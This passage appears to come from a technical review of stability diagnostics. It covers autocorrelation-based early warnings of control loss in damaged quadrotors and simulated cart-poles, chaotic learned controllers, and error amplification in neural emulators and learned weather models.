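van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested the method on quadrotors, drones with four propellers. They cut pieces off the blades of one propeller at a time to bring the drone closer to instability in known steps. Their autonomous drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage. At 15%, it occasionally did so in demanding conditions.

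They flew the drone 247 times, for about a minute each, with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. It hovered or followed a path, sometimes in wind from a large fan. They subtracted a moving average of three readings from each rotor's speed, then computed the autocorrelation over sliding windows of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds. They used the median autocorrelation for each rotor in each flight for the statistical comparison.

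The probability of superiority is the chance that a random value from a damaged drone is higher than one from the healthy drone, so 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.59 at 10% damage and 0.76 at 15%. A second drone with different flight software could still hover at 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as the damage increased.

The autocorrelation typically rose by only 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%, from a healthy level near 0.5. By the formula above, an estimate from a single window of 300 readings has an error of about 0.05, so a monitor would have to combine many windows to detect these changes. The analysis also treats the four rotors of a flight as independent, although they share the same wind and manoeuvres, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

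van Beers and colleagues name two important limits. The operator needs a reference from the healthy system, and if that system is already close to instability, it may fail before the reading clearly rises. The indicator also gives no estimate of the remaining distance to failure.

*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, a follow-up by van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), illustrates the second limit with simulations of a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart. Doubling the torque that tips the pole over raised the median autocorrelation from 0.74 to 0.79, and none of 100 poles fell. Reducing the cart's mass from 2 kg to 0.2 kg also gave 0.79, but one pole in 100 fell, and all of them fell at 0.1 kg. The autocorrelation also depended on the starting position. In the unmodified system, it was 0.74 when the cart started slightly off-centre and 0.71 when it started at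 the centre.

The follow-up also gives rules for choosing the settings. The signal should be the controller's output or a motor's response. The moving average should cover at most F_s/(4F_m) readings, where F_s is the number of readings per second and F_m is the lowest frequency at which the operator expects trouble. The autocorrelation window should be at least eight times as long. For 500 readings per second and 20 Hz, these rules give a moving average of 6 readings and an autocorrelation window of 48.

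With these settings, readings from real hovering flights did not differ between a healthy drone and one that had lost about 14.5% of one rotor's thrust. They differed only when the drones flew a figure of eight. With a loss of 21.5%, the reading was higher even during hovering, and three of five figure-of-eight flights crashed. An operator who measures only during easy operation may therefore miss the earlier stage of damage.

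### False and missing signals

The one-variable system shows how other changes can look like a loss of stability or hide one. The disturbances in this table have variance 1 unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Factor a | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Closer to instability | 0.9 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| Healthy, disturbances twice as large | 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
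| Healthy, successive disturbances correlated at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Healthy, plus a slow trend with the same variance as the signal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| Closer to instability, plus sensor noise with the same variance as the signal | 0.9 | 0.45 | 10.5 |

Stronger disturbances raise the variance as much as the weakened loop does, but leave the autocorrelation unchanged. Long gusts of wind, which push in the same direction for several readings, raise the autocorrelation even though the loop recovers as quickly as before. A noisy sensor lowers the autocorrelation and can make a weakened loop look more stable than a sound one.

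Subtracting a moving average removes slow trends, but it also changes the scale of the reading. Subtracting the average of the latest three values gives autocorrelations of only 0.13, 0.35 and 0.39 for factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A monitor set to raise an alarm only near 1 would never do so in this system. Readings are comparable only if the operator keeps the sampling rate and both window lengths fixed.

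Oscillations cause a different problem, because they can make autocorrelation fall as a loop nears instability. If the late-reacting controller from the start of this section uses a smaller correction k instead of 1.2, and noise is added, the loop becomes unstable at k = 1 and its lag-1 autocorrelation is 1/(1 + k). As k rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the autocorrelation falls from 0.67 to 0.50, while the variance rises from 2.4 to 67 times that of the noise. The oscillation near k = 1 has only six readings per cycle, so neighbouring values are not very similar. With 25 readings per cycle, the autocorrelation would approach 0.97. Sampling much faster than the expected oscillation, and recording the variance as well, avoids mistaking the fall in autocorrelation for a sign of stability.

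Even a good detector can't anticipate an abrupt failure. If a drone hits a wall or a motor suddenly breaks, the system doesn't gradually lose stability beforehand, so its recovery from disturbances doesn't slow. One large gust can also push a system that still recovers quickly from small disturbances into the basin of another stable state.

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) initially used the autocorrelation directly as the probability of losing control, but false alarms were a problem. Their improved detector compares recent values with two distributions, one from healthy flight and one expected near failure, and averages over several detectors with different settings. On recordings from four quadrotors, which included 91 real losses of control, it gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning.

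### Learned controllers

The drone and pole experiments used controllers built on explicit control laws or models. The studies do not show that these controllers were learned networks, so using the method on learned networks requires separate evidence that it works there.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the stability of learned controllers directly. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Young and Pugeault trained controllers with three well-known methods (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running. They disturbed the simulated body by 0.0001 and followed the disturbance through the network and the body together for 1,000 steps.

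When the controller did nothing, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents in the three simplest tasks, but SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced positive exponents in the four tasks with walking or running bodies. A Dreamer V3 controller keeping a two-legged body standing earned 973 of 1,000 points with an exponent of 0.169, at which a disturbance doubles about every four steps. A controller can therefore earn a high average score while moving chaotically. In a walking test with SAC, changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps and noticeably different total rewards.

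These positive exponents make critical slowing down harder to use, because it assumes that the system returns to its usual behaviour more and more slowly. A loop that is already chaotic in normal operation doesn't return to its earlier path, and the autocorrelation of its signals depends heavily on the rhythm of its movements. A developer could test the method in simulation by weakening a motor or lengthening a delay in small steps. The indicator would be useful if it changed before the controller failed but not after harmless changes, such as a different walking speed.

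Young and Pugeault also trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on disagreement between three futures that its internal model predicts from the same starting point. The exponent fell in six of seven tasks, and the controllers earned similar rewards. Performance with noise added to the observations improved in four of the six tasks they tested.

But the improvements did not match the changes in the exponents. The exponent fell most in the standing task, to 0.065, yet performance under noise hardly changed. In the task of swinging a pole upright, performance under noise improved although the exponent rose from 0.015 to 0.024. An exponent describes the effect of tiny disturbances, while the noise in this test was often large, so a tester should measure both the exponent and performance under noise.

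### Simulators that consume their own predictions

A simulator's error after several steps has two sources, as Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, set out:

e(t+1) ≈ J(t) e(t) + ε(t).

The new error ε(t) is what a single-step test measures. The Jacobian J(t) determines how much of the old error e(t) survives or grows, and ordinary training does not control it. If every step adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the old one by a, the total after k steps is

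ε (aᵏ − 1) / (a − 1).

Suppose a simulator adds an error of ε = 0.001 at each step and multiplies the error it already has by a. After 100 steps, the total error is 0.10 for a = 1.0002 but 2.6 for a = 1.05, although both simulators do equally well in a single-step test.

These values of a resemble the largest Jacobian eigenvalues that Ainslie and colleagues measured in 29 networks simulating the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic flow. Two networks predicted the next state directly. Their largest eigenvalues were 1.049 and 1.062, and their predictions became useless within a few tens to a few hundred steps. The other 27 predicted the rate of change, which a numerical integrator multiplied by a short time step and added to the state. Their Jacobians were close to the identity matrix, with a largest eigenvalue that was typically about 1.0002.

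A faithful simulator of a chaotic system must amplify small differences as fast as the real system does, so an eigenvalue below one is the wrong target. Ainslie and colleagues converted the eigenvalues to growth rates per unit of time. The direct networks had rates of 48 and 60, and the others had rates of at most 0.34, compared with a Lyapunov exponent of around 0.1 for the equation itself.

An eigenvalue near one is weak evidence that a network is accurate, because the time step is so short that even a network that had learned the wrong rate of change could have such an eigenvalue. Several of the 27 networks drifted away over long runs because their single-step errors were too large. Ainslie and colleagues also tested the formula after ten steps, but at a = 1.0002 amplification changes the formula's ten-step prediction by only 0.1%. The test therefore supports the part of the formula about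 new errors much more than the part about eigenvalues.

Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026), in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*, tried to control the amplification during training. Their network F_θ gives the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = F_θ(x). If it differs from the true rate F by at most ε, and its Lipschitz constant is L, the error at time t is at most

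(ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

Making L small would prevent the network from reproducing fast changes, so the method instead penalizes the squared difference between the Jacobians of F_θ and F. If the true equations are known, the program estimates this difference with Jacobian-vector products in ten random directions. If only recorded states are available, it does so along the recorded path.

The table gives the mean squared error in long test runs. Short training runs lasted two or five steps, and longer ones lasted five or ten.

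| Training | Two orbiting bodies | Rotating rigid body | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 14,100 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Longer runs | 0.017 | 1.62 | 2.91 |
| Short runs, penalty from known equations | 0.010 | 0.18 | 850,000 |
| Short runs, penalty from recorded states | 264 | 0.15 | 3.59 |

In all three systems, the network trained on short runs without a penalty predicted the rate of change more accurately than the network trained on longer runs. Choosing a network by this accuracy would have meant picking the one whose simulations exploded every time. The penalties helped greatly, but neither was reliable in all three systems. Janvier and colleagues attribute the poor result with the known Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation to its very large Jacobian, which makes the penalty hard to tune.

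The lowest error for the rigid body is misleading, because some of those simulated motions collapsed. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from a more accurate Jacobian. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, longer training reduced the Jacobian error about 40 times as much as the penalty from recorded states did, but its long runs were only slightly more accurate than those with the penalty.

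The choice of training states can matter as much as the loss function. A simulator's errors take it to states that the real system never visits, and it may not have learned how to return from them. In *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems*, Balogh, Saint-Martin and Ribes trained networks on a single path through an extended version of the Lorenz model, and the simulations became unstable. Training on states spread across the whole range of each variable solved the problem.

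### Weather models that respond too little

A simulator can also amplify small differences too weakly. In the atmosphere, tiny errors grow first in small, fast motions such as thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. The smaller the error, the faster it grows, so better measurements add less and less forecast time. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. If errors of every size instead doubled once a day, reducing the initial error a thousandfold would extend the forecast by about ten days.

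*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts that started from slightly different states. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The learned models were still chaotic, but small and large differences grew at the same rate, so the small ones stayed far too small.

The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified system with slow and fast variables. The networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, did not reproduce the fast growth. Those trained on all the variables at every step of the numerical solver reproduced something like it, but forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately.

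Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model with four published versions, showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time lacked the fast growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version had much faster growth but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. It also feeds its predictions back 24 times as often, which gives it more chances to add errors, so the faster growth may not be the only reason for its lower accuracy. At the smallest scales, its forecasts eventually differed from one another by more than is physically possible, so some of the growth may be artificial.

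*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. On large scales, the differences between forecasts grew realistically. On scales of about 400 km, the differences in NeuralGCM-ENS started more than ten times too small and shrank during the first hours instead of growing quickly. In the other three models, they started near their natural maximum, so the experiment could not show whether tiny differences would have grown fast enough. All the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021.

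To find this fault, a tester needs initial differences of several sizes and a trusted physics-based model for comparison. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large initial differences grew similarly in both kinds of model, so a test using only large differences would have missed the fault. A forecaster who starts from very small differences would get forecasts that agree too closely and would underestimate the uncertainty.
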